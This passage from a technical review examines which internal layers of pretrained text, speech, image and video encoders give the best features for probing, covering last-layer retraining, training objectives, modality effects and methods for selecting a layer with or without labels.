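Odonnat and colleagues explain that models with more pretraining gain less from a better reading point because they are more likely to have seen images like those in the task. That likelihood should depend more on the number of images than on the number of tokens, but the pattern doesn't hold when pretraining is measured in images. AIMv2 processed three times as many images as DINOv3 and still gains more from a better reading point. DINOv3's token count is high partly because its training cuts each image into ten crops. The comparison between DINOv2 and DINOv3 is the most informative, since both learn by self-distillation, but it is only one pair. In this study, Odonnat and colleagues call their findings "observational, not causal", a more cautious position than the earlier one.

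### Retraining the last layer

If the last layer loses information because of its training target, a different target should restore it. Bolya and colleagues tested this on their 50-block Perception Encoder by training a copy whose last layer had to reproduce layer 41 of the frozen original, which performs close to best on many tasks. During training, they hid 75 per cent of the patches and randomly skipped parts of the network. The copy's last layer did well on detection, segmentation and depth but still fell short on tracking, so they added a second target, the similarities between patches computed with SAM 2.1, Meta's model for outlining objects. With SAM 2.1 as the only target, the last layer improved at tracking but got worse at everything else. The table shows the results with both targets.

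| Task | Original: last layer | Original: best layer | Retrained: last layer | Retrained: best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking (higher is better) | 42.8 | 56.8 (layer 32) | 61.5 | 61.5 (layer 50) |
| Segmentation (higher is better) | 38.6 | 41.5 (layer 44) | 48.9 | 49.3 (layer 49) |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.309 | 0.249 (layer 39) | 0.275 | 0.262 (layer 46) |

The last layer catches up completely on tracking and almost completely on segmentation. On depth, it recovers a little over half of what it had lost and remains worse than layer 39 of the original. The tracking and segmentation scores exceed those of every layer in the original network, so some of the improvement must come from SAM 2.1 or the extra training, not only from moving existing features to later layers.

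In a second retraining, Bolya and colleagues discarded the encoder's last three blocks, connected layer 47 to a small Llama model, and trained both models together on 70 million examples to predict text about images and videos. In shorter trial runs, connecting Llama at layer 47 gave an average score of 78.1, against 75.9 at layer 50 and 76.9 at layer 41, so dropping a few blocks helped even when the encoder could adapt. After the full training, the last remaining layer performed best in every category of question. One category was finding the object that a phrase describes. The training data contained no examples of this task, so the ability most likely came from features that the middle layers already had.

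Other groups address this problem during pretraining. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) starts from I-JEPA, an image model that, like its video counterpart V-JEPA, learns to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself, the teacher. Lowe and colleagues changed only which teacher layer the network predicts, then measured how well an attentive probe on the resulting encoder classified ImageNet images. The best single target was layer 2 in a small encoder with 12 blocks and layer 6 in a larger one. The final layer, I-JEPA's usual target, was worse in both. Predicting a hidden layer together with the final layer beat predicting any single hidden layer.

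The full method, Bootleg, predicts the teacher's first block and every fourth block from the encoder's last layer, so that layer has to carry information from several depths at once. Bootleg beats I-JEPA by 7.4 to 12.5 points on ImageNet under I-JEPA's own probing protocol. The targets account for only part of that margin, because Bootleg also corrects errors in I-JEPA's masking code and changes the training schedule. But the sweep over target layers isolates their effect and shows that the choice of target changes how useful the encoder's output is. A more useful output doesn't show that the last layer is now better than the middle ones, since the new targets may have improved those too.

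The same uncertainty applies to video. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) uses deep self-supervision. According to TechTalks' *Why Meta's V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026), this method applies the loss at several intermediate layers as well as at the end, and lets information about fine spatial detail reach the final layers. The loss also covers predictions for the visible patches, not only the hidden ones. Testing every layer of V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 on the same tasks would show whether the last layer catches up with earlier ones, which a higher score from the new model's output would not show.

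Retraining is direct evidence for specialisation, because the lost features return when the last layer is trained to produce something different. Bolya and colleagues' spatial training used no labels for the tasks in the table, so the last layer did not improve by learning the answers. One controlled experiment, on corrupted pictures, supports distribution shift. Fine-tuning results also support it, but specialisation explains them equally well. A cleaner test would be to continue the original pretraining task on pictures from the new source, without new labels, and check whether the decline disappears. The evidence for compression in large encoders consists of measurements taken alongside the scores. To test this explanation, researchers could train the last layers to hold a higher effective rank while keeping the objective and data fixed.

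## Is the difference due to modality, training objective or task?

The best layer varies more within text, audio and video than between them. Much of the variation depends on the task, even within a single network, and some depends on the training objective. Modality has a smaller effect, which comes partly from how much the input has been processed before the first block. This ranking is tentative because most studies change the objective, the data and the task at once.

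### Best layers in the three modalities

The table collects results from the text, audio and video sections. It gives each best layer as a relative depth, where the last layer is 1.00.

| Modality | Model | Pretraining objective | Task | Best relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama 3 8B | next token | true or false statements | 0.38 |
| Text | Pythia 410M | next token | 32 embedding tasks | about 0.5 |
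| Text | BERT Base | masked prediction | finding names | 0.92 |
| Text | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 | next token | embedding tasks | last few layers |
| Text | Qwen3-Embedding 8B | matching texts | embedding tasks | 1.00 or just below |
| Audio | wav2vec 2.0 Base | masked prediction | absolute pitch | 0.08 |
| Audio | wav2vec 2.0 Base | masked prediction | phonemes | 0.67 |
| Audio | HuBERT Base | masked prediction | phonemes | 0.75 |
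| Audio | WavLM Base | masked prediction | fake speech | 0.33 or 0.92, depending on the study |
| Audio | XLS-R | masked prediction | fake singing | 0.38 |
| Audio | Whisper Medium | transcription | speech disorder | 0.54–0.63 |
| Video | V-JEPA 2 Large | masked prediction | impossible events | 0.33–0.67 |
| Video | V-JEPA 2 Large | masked prediction | actions | 0.92–0.96 |
| Video | Gemma 4 E4B | next token | actions | 0.31–0.36 |
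| Video | LTX-Video | removing noise | physical plausibility | 0.50 |
| Video | Qwen3-VL-Embedding | matching pairs | actions | 1.00 |

The best layer's relative depth ranges from 0.38 to the last layer in text, from 0.08 to 0.92 in audio and from 0.31 to the last layer in video. These ranges are so wide that knowing the modality helps little in choosing a layer. The figures are less precise than two decimals suggest, because most studies picked the best layer by its test score and neighbouring layers often score within a point of each other.

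The modalities differ in some respects. Audio is the only one where the best layer is sometimes next to the input, because it is the only one with a task like measuring pitch. Speech encoders show the clearest progression, from acoustic features to speech sounds to words. In video models, the direction of motion becomes readable about a third of the way up. In text models, tasks follow only a loose order across layers. An average best depth for each modality would mean little, because it would depend on which tasks researchers chose.

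The two rows for V-JEPA 2 Large have the same network, training and kind of input, as do the two rows for wav2vec 2.0 Base, so each pair shows how far the task alone can move the best layer.

### Next-token prediction in image and video models

Skean and colleagues argue that the middle-layer peak in language models comes from the training objective and would appear in any modality. They base this on probing five image models on ImageNet. Only AIM, which predicts the next patch, peaked before its last layer. The other four were ViT, trained on labelled photographs; BEiT and MAE, trained to fill in hidden patches; and DINOv2.

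An older model fits the same pattern. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues shrank images to 32 by 32 pixels, reduced their colours to a palette of 512, and trained a GPT-2-style transformer to predict each pixel from the ones before it. In the 48-block version, iGPT-L, the accuracy of linear probes on three small image datasets rose until about the middle of the network and then fell steadily. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 2.4 points lower at the last layer than at the best layer.

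In AIM, accuracy peaks slightly later and drops less by the last layer. According to *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (2024), layer 20 of the 32-block version classified 84.0 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 82.4 per cent for the last layer. In three smaller versions, the best layer beat the last by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Layer 20 beat the last layer on 12 of 15 image tasks, by up to 8.1 points on infographic-style pictures. On microscope images of cells, the last layer was better by 1.7 points.

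*An Empirical Study of Autoregressive Pre-training from Videos* (Rajasegaran, Radosavovic and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to video with a model called Toto. A separate program turns each frame into 256 tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a Llama-style transformer with 12, 16 or 22 blocks predicts them one at a time across 16 frames. The paper's project page reports that performance on image classification, action recognition and tracking peaked at about half the depth in all three sizes. The exception was robot tasks, where the last layers were as good as the middle ones for picking up objects.

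These three models have their best layers at relative depths of about 0.5 to 0.63 on most tasks, and none of them was trained on text. This is good evidence that next-token training can produce a middle-layer peak in any modality. However, AIM differs from the other four image models in its training data as well as its objective. It was trained mostly on about two billion web images, with a small share of ImageNet, so the distribution shift that Odonnat and colleagues blame could also explain its decline.

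iGPT-L makes the data a less likely explanation. It learned from ImageNet alone, as MAE did, and both learned to predict pixels, yet iGPT-L's best features are in the middle and MAE's are at the end. The comparison isn't perfect, because the published iGPT-L curves come from CIFAR and similar datasets, while MAE's comes from ImageNet. But Chen and colleagues found a single strong peak in every setting they tried.

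MAE also has a separate decoder, which developers discard after pretraining, while iGPT has none. Chen and colleagues suggest that each position in iGPT first gathers information from its surroundings, and the later layers then use it to predict the next pixel. If so, the second half of the network would act as a built-in decoder, and MAE's advantage at the last layer would come from having a separate one. Next-token prediction would then matter only because models trained this way usually lack a separate decoder.

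AIM offers a partial test because it has a separate prediction module, a stack of 12 small feed-forward blocks on top of the transformer. In the smallest version, adding this module raised the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet from 64.0 to 70.0 per cent. So the module does some of the conversion to pixels, though the best layer of the largest AIM is still 12 blocks from the end. Either the module is too weak to do the whole conversion, or next-token training affects the late layers in some other way. Replacing the module with a transformer of the same size raised accuracy by only another 0.5 points, which is some evidence against the first explanation.

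The cleanest way to isolate the effect of the objective is to train the same network with two objectives. Chen and colleagues did this by training iGPT-L a second time to fill in hidden pixels, as BERT does with words. Probes on this version did worse at every layer, and its best layer was more than 1 point behind on CIFAR-10 and 6 points behind on ImageNet. In a similar comparison in the AIM study, accuracy was 78.2 per cent with next-patch training and 77.8 per cent with 75 per cent of the patches hidden. Both comparisons measure how good the features are and leave open whether the objective changed which layer was best.

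In a next-token model, later tokens draw on more of the input than earlier ones, so averaging all the tokens gives too much weight to those that draw on little of it. In Toto, attention pooling scored 61.1 per cent on ImageNet, while averaging scored 53.2 per cent at the same layer. That gap is larger than most of the differences between layers in this literature, so a comparison of objectives that uses averaging throughout may disadvantage next-token models.

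### Early peaks without next-token prediction

Next-token prediction isn't necessary for an early peak. Meta's Perception Encoder, which was trained by contrastive matching, tracks objects best at layer 32 of 50, and no speech encoder in the table was trained to predict the next token. Next-token prediction also doesn't guarantee an early peak, as the row for Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 shows.

Skean and colleagues tested image models only on ImageNet classification. Tracking would have given different results, because it has little to do with the captions that contrastive encoders learn from.

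*Seeing Before Answering* (2026) compares layers of the image encoders in two video chat models on recognising actions in video. Shallow and middle layers were much weaker in both. In LLaVA-Video, layer 25 was best and the default, layer 26, was close behind. In Video-LLaVA, whose encoder is CLIP, accuracy stayed high across the upper layers and then dropped clearly at the last. Captions describe actions, so contrastive training should keep actions readable until near the last layer, but captions give no such help with patch-by-patch tracking.

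Training also changes how video models' sensitivity to frame order varies with depth. *Not All Layers Are Equal in Image-to-Video Transfer* (2026) compares how much each layer's vectors change when a clip's frames are out of order with how much they change when its appearance is altered. In all four models tested, early layers respond more to appearance and deeper layers more to order. The shift is gradual in VideoMAE and V-JEPA, but in models trained on video and text together, such as ViCLIP, sensitivity to order falls in the first few layers and recovers later. These patterns were similar across model sizes and datasets. The measure doesn't show how well a probe would do, and the two groups of models also differ in their training data.

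The task a video network was trained for can also determine which layers matter most to its output. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024) finds groups of related vectors inside two networks and ranks them by their importance to the output. In TCOW, trained to follow an object through a video, layer 3 was by far the most important and the last layer the least. In a VideoMAE trained to classify actions, layers 6 and 12 were the most important. Unlike probing, this method gives evidence about what the networks use, but it was applied to only two networks.

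### Diversity of the pretraining data

*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* proposes a third cause, the diversity of the pretraining data. Its selection method, LOES, picks a small set of layers for each task, adding one layer at a time. The table shows its choices for two tasks per encoder, with layers apparently numbered from 0 and listed in the order selected. The image tasks are identifying car models and identifying bird species. The text tasks are sorting requests to a digital assistant by topic and recognising emotion, and the speech tasks are detecting fake speech and recognising emotion.

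| Encoder | Pretraining objective | Layers for the first task | Layers for the second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | contrastive, images and text | 5, 6, 4 | 8, 9, 10 |
| MAE | masked prediction | 11, 10, 9 | no separate set listed |
| DINOv2 | self-distillation | 11, 10, 7 | 11, 6, 7 |
| DINOv3 | self-distillation | 11, 10, 9 | 11, 10, 4 |
| DeiT | labels and a teacher network | 8, 9, 7 | 9, 10, 8 |
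| ViT | labels | 10, 9, 8 | 10, 11, 9 |
| BERT Base | masked prediction | 11, 10, 6, 7 | 7, 10, 6, 9 |
| ModernBERT | masked prediction | 3, 21, 1, 5 | 1, 21, 14, 5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | masked prediction | 3, 0, 1, 2 | 7, 6, 8, 5 |

These networks all have 12 blocks except ModernBERT, a newer version of BERT, which has 22. LOES picks the first layer in each list independently of the others, so that layer is the closest to a best single layer. LOES picks the rest for what they add to the layers already chosen, so a layer can be listed without being good by itself.

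The study argues that CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and the DINO models, trained on at least 142 million images, use early to middle layers, while MAE, DeiT and ViT, trained on versions of ImageNet, use late ones. The table supports this only for CLIP on cars. Layer 11, the last one, is the first choice for both DINO models on both tasks. DeiT learned from ImageNet alone but never uses layer 11, and its three layers for birds are the same as CLIP's. The models' objectives also vary with their data, since CLIP is the only contrastive model in the table. The study also uses this table to argue that the objective shapes the choice of layers.

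The text encoder results are even harder to explain by a single cause. BERT Base and ModernBERT are both text models with the same kind of training objective, and they were tested on the same two tasks. For sorting requests, LOES first chose the last of BERT's 12 layers but the fourth of ModernBERT's 22. This choice may not be very stable, because the study lists a second set for ModernBERT on that task (3, 15, 1, 4), which shares only two layers with the first. Changing the language of a task had less effect. In a multilingual version of ModernBERT, LOES chose layer 6 and the last layer for every language tested.

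The speech rows give the clearest evidence that the task matters. For the same wav2vec 2.0 network, LOES selected layers 0 to 3 for detecting fake speech and layers 5 to 8 for recognising emotion. The fake-speech result needs some caution because it comes from ASVspoof 2019, where silence at the start of clips inflates the earliest layers' scores. For fake-speech detection on other datasets, Serrano and colleagues chose the eighth layer of wav2vec 2.0 Base. The best layer therefore depends on both the task and the dataset used to represent it.

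Image segmentation shows a similar contrast without the problem of silence. LOES selected layers 0, 9 and 11 of DINOv2 for labelling every pixel with a category, but only middle and late layers for the car and bird tasks. Marking the exact edge of an object takes fine spatial detail, which the first block still holds in a form close to the original image.

### One network, several modalities

A network that takes several kinds of input removes many of these differences, because the same weights and objective serve all of them. Most multimodal language models still use separate pretrained encoders for sound and images. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* studies two models without these encoders, Google's Gemma 4 12B (48 blocks) and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling-Small (42 blocks). Gemma cuts sound into 40-millisecond windows and images into 48-by-48-pixel patches, then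 uses a single matrix to turn each raw piece into a token vector. Inkling starts from a spectral description of the sound and first passes image patches through a small four-layer network.

The study used a version of CCA to compare each layer's vectors for speech with labels for speech sounds and words. Similarity to speech sounds peaked at layer 8 in Gemma and layer 7 in Inkling, and similarity to words peaked at layer 9 in both. Both then dropped quickly, while similarity to the meaning of the whole sentence began to grow at layer 10 and stayed high. By the same measure, HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 kept their information about speech sounds after the peak. All the models received speech, so the difference probably comes from training. A speech encoder has to predict sound at its final layer, whereas a language model can discard information about how words sounded once it has recognised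 them.

Speech sounds therefore peak at a relative depth of about 0.17 in these two language models, compared with 0.67 to 0.75 for phonemes in wav2vec 2.0 Base and HuBERT Base. However, all four peaks are at blocks 7 to 9. Relative depth is misleading here because the language models process speech in the first quarter of the network and use the rest for other work. Counting blocks doesn't always solve this, since the 24-block wav2vec 2.0 peaks for speech sounds at layers 11 and 18 to 19.

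Gemma's image vectors gave their best overall score at layer 10, on a set of ten classification and clustering tasks. Speech and images therefore reach a useful form within a few layers of each other in the same network, which suggests that modality by itself has little effect on depth. However, the study tested only the first 12 layers for images, so a later layer could score higher. It also evaluated images with trained probes and clustering but speech with similarity scores, and it did not compare layers for written text.

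In another experiment in the study, the first dozen blocks of Gemma and Inkling behaved much like separate encoders that share weights. The 1,142 test questions could only be answered by combining a picture and a recording. Each network processed the question, picture and recording separately up to a given layer, then together. Joining them as late as layer 12 left accuracy close to its normal level, 40.4 per cent for Gemma and 43.8 for Inkling. Joining them later lowered accuracy to about 37 per cent for Inkling and to the chance level of 25 per cent for Gemma.

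Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues found an early peak for actions in Gemma 4 E4B, at layer 14. Unlike the 12B model, E4B has a separate vision encoder in front of its 42 blocks, so layer 14 is early in the language model but fairly late in the processing of the video. The relative depth in the table therefore understates how much processing the video has been through by that layer.

### Matching sound to picture in four models

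The best layer can vary even when the modalities and the task stay fixed. In *SyncRA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) probed four language models that take audio and video together. They divided each clip into intervals of about one or two seconds and averaged the audio vectors and the video vectors separately within each interval. They trained one small linear map, shared by both modalities, to bring the audio and video vectors from the same interval closer together. The score is how often a vector's nearest match in the other modality comes from the same interval, which would happen 1.0 to 2.3 per cent of the time by chance.

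| Model (blocks) | One quarter of the depth (%) | Half (%) | Three quarters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni (28) | 11.4 | 16.5 | 20.0 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 (36) | 78.6 | 74.4 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni (48) | 13.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 |
| Nemotron (52) | 13.3 | 14.1 | 12.9 |

The best of the three depths is one quarter in MiniCPM-o, one half in Nemotron and three quarters in the two Qwen models. The best depth is unclear for two of these models, because Nemotron's scores differ by little more than a point and Qwen3-Omni's upper two by a tenth of a point. But MiniCPM-o's score falls by more than half between the middle and three quarters, while Qwen2.5-Omni's rises with depth. With only three depths, the true peaks could lie elsewhere, but choosing other depths would not make those two profiles similar.

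Something other than modality, task and the broad type of objective must explain the difference between these models. They also differ in how they arrange audio and video tokens in the sequence, in their pretrained encoders and in their training data. In addition, the probes for MiniCPM-o used only the first minute of each clip. The table can't show which of these factors matters.

Xu, Li and colleagues then changed the objective directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni to answer questions about videos, once with ordinary training and once with an extra loss at block 36 that pulls together audio and video vectors from the same moment. Without any linear map, the share of correct matches at block 36 was 13.4 per cent with ordinary training and 96.9 per cent with the extra loss, compared with 3.4 and 31.1 per cent at the last block. Both versions used the same starting network, videos and questions,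 so the extra loss caused the improvement, which was largest in the block where they applied it. This is better evidence for the effect of the objective than any comparison between published encoders, although the objective was added after pretraining.

### Raw signals, long units and the choice of tasks

The modalities differ physically, and this affects the first layers most. A text model starts from a learned vector for each word or word fragment, which is often enough to identify the part of speech, whereas a speech model starts from measurements of air pressure. The first three blocks of Gemma 4 12B turn this raw signal into something very close to a standard spectral description, with a similarity of 0.95 at layer 3. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 do this in convolutional layers, which a sweep over blocks doesn't include.

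Processing raw input seems to take few extra layers. Inkling receives a spectral description from the start, yet it is only one layer ahead of Gemma for speech sounds and level with it for words. The two networks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of raw input, but it gives no sign that raw input pushes everything else much deeper.

The length of a meaningful unit may matter more. A word that takes half a second to say covers 25 vectors in HuBERT and about 12 in Gemma, while in text it is usually one or two tokens. Attention takes several blocks to combine those pieces into a single vector that represents the word. Units in video are longer still. Each Toto token describes part of a single frame, so the network can only represent movement by comparing tokens from different frames. Even in V-JEPA 2, whose tokens cover two frames, the direction of motion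 becomes readable only a third of the way through the network. Unit length probably explains why the progression from simple to complex features is clear in audio and video but loose in text, where the tokens are already close to whole words.

The rest of the difference may lie in the benchmarks. Speech benchmarks cover pitch, speech sounds, speakers, emotion and forgery, which range from properties of the signal to properties of the message. Text benchmarks mostly cover topics, sentiment and similarity of meaning, and video benchmarks mostly cover actions and physical events. If text benchmarks had as many tasks about spelling and letter patterns as speech benchmarks have about sound, more text tasks might well have their best layer near the input.

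Researchers could test the effect of modality directly by giving Gemma 4 12B the same sentences as text and as speech, with the same topic or sentiment labels, and probing all 48 layers. If modality matters only until the network has recognised the words, probe accuracy on speech should lag behind accuracy on text for the first nine or ten layers and then follow it closely. If accuracy still peaked at clearly different layers for speech and text, modality would have an effect that neither the training objective nor the task could explain.

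## Choosing a single layer

The best layer depends so heavily on the task that a layer number from one paper rarely works for another task. Users can choose a layer by testing every layer on labelled examples, computing a score for each layer from unlabelled inputs, or following a fixed rule, such as using the layer 60 per cent of the way through the model.

### The cost of a labelled sweep

A sweep takes fairly little computing because the network runs only once per example. In the study by Odonnat and colleagues, running a batch of 512 images through the 12-block ViT-B and reading eight points in every block produces 49,152 pooled vectors, or about 150 megabytes. Each point then needs one logistic regression. Labels usually cost more than the computing.

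A few labels per class are enough to choose a layer when the layers differ a lot in accuracy. In their sweep of video models, Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues trained each probe on eight clips per class, or 808 clips for the 101 classes of UCF101. Layer 14 of Gemma 4 E4B beat the last layer by 9.4 points on UCF101, and the standard deviation of its accuracy across ten random seeds was only 0.6 points, so almost any single run would have found the gap. For V-JEPA 2 on the Breakfast videos, the best layer beat the last by 2.2 points, and the standard deviation was 2.4. The probes for each layer use the same training clips, so the differences between layers vary less than the scores do, but a single run could still rank them in the wrong order.

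The layer also has to be chosen without using the test data. Acharya and colleagues divided their words into three groups and, for each test group, used the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two. They first probed every fourth layer, but this gave deeper models more layers to choose from and so more chances for one to score high by luck. They switched to probing the same number of depths in every model.

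When a new task has almost no labels, labels from related tasks can be used to choose the layer. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) does this for detecting false answers from language models and wrong steps in mathematical reasoning. For question answering, it holds out one dataset as the target and uses the other five as sources. In each source, it uses 70 per cent of the questions to find the direction that best separates true answers from false ones (the difference between the two class averages) and tests that direction on the other 30 per cent. It then fixes the layer with the highest average AUC across the sources, without using the target's labels or test set. Because each direction is fitted and tested within a single dataset, this procedure favours layers that work well within many datasets, which may not be the layers whose directions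 transfer to a new one.

### When the validation data misleads

Choosing a layer without using the test set prevents inflated scores but doesn't guarantee a good layer. In XEUS, the layer that Hurt and Yang chose on development data for detecting fake singing had an error 2.3 points higher than the best layer's. The last layer's error was 2.0 points higher than the best layer's, so comparing layers on labelled data did no better than using the last layer.

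Development error was a poor guide to how XEUS's layers ranked on the test set. The rank correlation between development and test error was 0.29 across all 19 layers and −0.03 among layers 8 to 13. The best layer on the development set also depended on which of Hurt and Yang's four random seeds were combined. Of the 15 possible combinations, layer 8 was best in ten, layer 11 in three and layer 9 in two, usually by less than a tenth of a point. Layer 10, the best on the test set, was never best on the development set.

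Hurt and Yang's experiments can't distinguish between two possible causes. The development errors may have been too small to rank the layers, or the familiar synthesisers may have favoured different layers from the unfamiliar ones. For one commercial synthesiser tested separately, the development ranking of XEUS's layers agreed fairly well with the test ranking (0.74), and layer 8 was the best choice on clean audio. They suggest choosing the layer on synthesisers held out of training, or on damaged audio, but haven't tried either.

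### Scores that need no labels

A label-free method scores each layer by the geometry of its vectors and selects the layer with the highest or lowest score. This saves labeling more than computation, because the network still has to run a sample of inputs through every layer.

Researchers disagree about which shape is good. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) bases its scores on several ideas, including that the best layers compress redundant information and that they have a high capacity for information. The first idea suggests looking for few directions and the second for many. Skean and colleagues, who treat compression in the middle layers as useful, advise users of next-token transformers to find the best layers by measuring the entropy among the tokens of a text. They also suggest testing layers between 20 and 70 per cent of the depth on the task itself. The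 entropy is of little use for BERT because it hardly changes with depth. Choosing the layer with the highest RankMe, the effective rank of the pooled vectors, follows the second idea. Both ideas can work because the entropy compares tokens within one text, while RankMe compares whole texts.

Local intrinsic dimension estimates how many directions the vectors spread in near a given point. On a plane, doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours, and in *d* dimensions it takes in 2 to the power *d* times as many. If rᵢ is the distance from a vector z to its i-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

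d(z) = [ (1 / (k − 2)) · Σ log(r_k / rᵢ) ]⁻¹,

where the sum runs from i = 1 to k − 1. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues use k = 100 and take the harmonic mean over all inputs to get one number per layer. On a plane, the tenth neighbour is about 32 per cent as far away as the hundredth. In 20 dimensions it is about 89 per cent as far away, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is high.

### Regret over 21 comparisons

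Regret is the score lost by using the chosen layer instead of the best one:

R(g) = P(ℓ*) − P(ℓ_g),

where P is the score on the task, ℓ* is the best layer and ℓ_g is the layer that rule g picks. In LAYERSCOPE, Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues calculated it for seven video models on three tasks, which makes 21 comparisons. The table gives regret in points out of 100.

| Rule | Mean | Median | Worst | Better / equal / worse than the last layer |
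|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest RankMe | 1.43 | 0.81 | 5.58 | 8 / 9 / 4 |
| Always the last layer | 2.49 | 0.90 | 16.94 | – |
| Highest effective rank after standardising | 3.99 | 1.47 | 21.72 | 10 / 3 / 8 |
| Lowest local dimension | 4.47 | 0.63 | 23.80 | 7 / 4 / 10 |
| Highest local dimension | 9.97 | 3.74 | 47.34 | 3 / 6 / 12 |

RankMe has the lowest mean regret, but a few large errors drive these averages. Choosing the layer with the lowest local dimension gives the smallest median regret but ranks fourth by mean because it sometimes fails badly. Gemma 4 accounts for about 60 per cent of the gap between the last layer and the best one, summed over the 21 comparisons. A selector offers no gain for an embedding model such as Qwen3-VL-Embedding, whose last layer was the best in all three comparisons.

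Even the layer with the best average score would have a regret of about 0.2 points in this table, because Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues find the best layer separately for each random seed, and a different layer sometimes scores highest by chance. The last layer loses another 2.3 points, and RankMe recovers a little under half of them.

*Reading Between the Layers* (2026), a larger test on text models, uses a fixed formula to calculate a score, SGI, from the geometry of the vectors. Over 383 evaluations of encoders, choosing layers by SGI gained 1.20 points over the last layer. This was 40 per cent of the gain available from the best layer, a similar share to the smaller test. SGI chose one of the three best layers in 52 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for the best score based on a single measurement. The last layer was among the three best in 39 per cent.

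### Why a correlated score can pick the wrong layer

Correlation depends on how all the layers are ranked, but selection depends only on which layer ranks first. For example, if accuracy in a 12-block encoder rises from 50 per cent at layer 1 to 84 per cent at layer 9, then falls to 82, 78 and 74 per cent over the last three layers, selection depends only on whether layer 9 is ranked first.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
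|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50 | 55 | 60 | 64 | 68 | 72 | 76 | 80 | 84 | 82 | 78 | 74 |

A label-free score that rises at every layer has a rank correlation of 0.85 with accuracy. But the layer with the highest score is layer 12, where accuracy is 10 points lower than at the best layer. Most of the correlation comes from the early layers, which no one would choose.

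In its retrieval tests, LAYERSCOPE (Arcos-Holzinger et al.) measured the distance between the cloud of text vectors and the cloud of video vectors for every pair of text and video layers. A smaller distance went with better retrieval in eight of ten comparisons. But the pair with the smallest distance was never the best pair, and its nDCG@10 was on average 0.30 below the best pair's, compared with 0.01 below for the models' default outputs. The distance ignores which text belongs to which video, so two clouds can overlap almost perfectly while every caption sits next to the wrong clip. Part of the correlation also comes from depth itself, since both distance and retrieval quality change towards the output. Accounting for relative depth weakened the average correlation from −0.51 to −0.28.

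A metric can also rank layers poorly and still choose a better one than the last layer. RankMe correlated negatively with the scores of Gemma 4's layers on both UCF101 tasks, but its regret was at most 5.6 points in every comparison. The last layer's regret was 16.9 points on clustering with Gemma 4, so RankMe's choice there was at least 11 points better.

The sign of a correlation can also change with the task. In LCO-Embedding-Omni, the correlation between local dimension and score was +0.94 on Breakfast, −0.37 on UCF101 classification and −0.66 on UCF101 clustering. Without labels, nobody could know whether to pick the layer with the highest local dimension or the lowest.

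Any label-free score depends only on the inputs, so it gives the same layer for every task on the same recordings. In HuBERT Base, absolute pitch is easiest to read at layer 1 and phonemes at layer 9, so no single layer is best for both.

*Unify Variables in Neural Scaling Laws for General Audio Representations* (2025) found that representation quality follows the RankMe score along a power law across audio models of different sizes and training budgets. That could help to choose between encoders, but evidence from comparing models doesn't help to choose a layer within one.

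### Isotropy in audio encoders

The best result for a label-free selector is in speech recognition for languages with few recordings. *Listening at the Right Layer* and a companion study, *Where to Read a Frozen Audio Encoder* (2026), both report that the selector lowered the character error rate, the share of characters transcribed incorrectly, in 11 of 12 combinations of language and encoder.

The selector combines two measurements. Isotropy is high when the vectors spread evenly in all directions. The participation ratio, like effective rank, counts the directions in use:

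(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal directions. Four equal variances give 4, and variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.06. The selector normalises both measurements, averages them and takes the layer with the highest result.

The average error fell by a relative 17.0 per cent, which would turn an error rate of 50 per cent into 41.5 per cent. For the large wav2vec 2.0, tested on six languages, it fell by 23.9 per cent. These six combinations are half of the total, so the other half must have averaged a reduction of about 10 per cent.

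The same study found that higher isotropy is not better for some encoders. Training an encoder to predict clusters of sound, as in HuBERT, can concentrate the useful differences in a few directions. The best layer may then have low isotropy, so the rule needs to account for how the encoder was trained. *Listening at the Right Layer* therefore treats the selector's choice as a candidate to check with labels.

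Adding a few labels helps a lot in choosing a layer. QuickLayer, a method in *Where to Read a Frozen Audio Encoder*, takes a weighted combination of the geometry score and the score of a probe trained on a few labelled examples. It recovered 83 to 89 per cent of the avoidable loss from using the last layer. The label-free scores for video and text recovered 40 to 50 per cent, but they were tested on different encoders and tasks.

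### Eight reading points in every block

A fixed rule for choosing a layer needs neither labels nor a score. Odonnat and colleagues ran the most thorough search for one, training over 144,000 probes on 15 image encoders and nine language models. They read the vectors at eight points inside each block, rather than only the block's output. The language models account for 54,528 of the probes, from 284 blocks, eight points per block and 24 tasks.

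| Point, in order | Vectors read there |
|---|---|
| First normalisation | the incoming stream, rescaled for attention to read |
| Attention | the update that attention computes |
| First addition | the stream with that update added |
| Second normalisation | this stream, rescaled for the feed-forward network to read |
| First linear map | the same vectors mapped to a greater length |
| Activation | the result of the feed-forward network's non-linear step |
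| Second linear map | the feed-forward update, back at the original length |
| Second addition | the stream that leaves the block |

In its simple form, the feed-forward network computes W₂σ(W₁x), where x is a token's normalised vector and σ is a non-linear function. The first linear map outputs W₁x, and the activation outputs σ(W₁x). Many newer networks multiply σ(W₁x), component by component, by another linear map of x. In those networks, Odonnat and colleagues read the activation after that multiplication.

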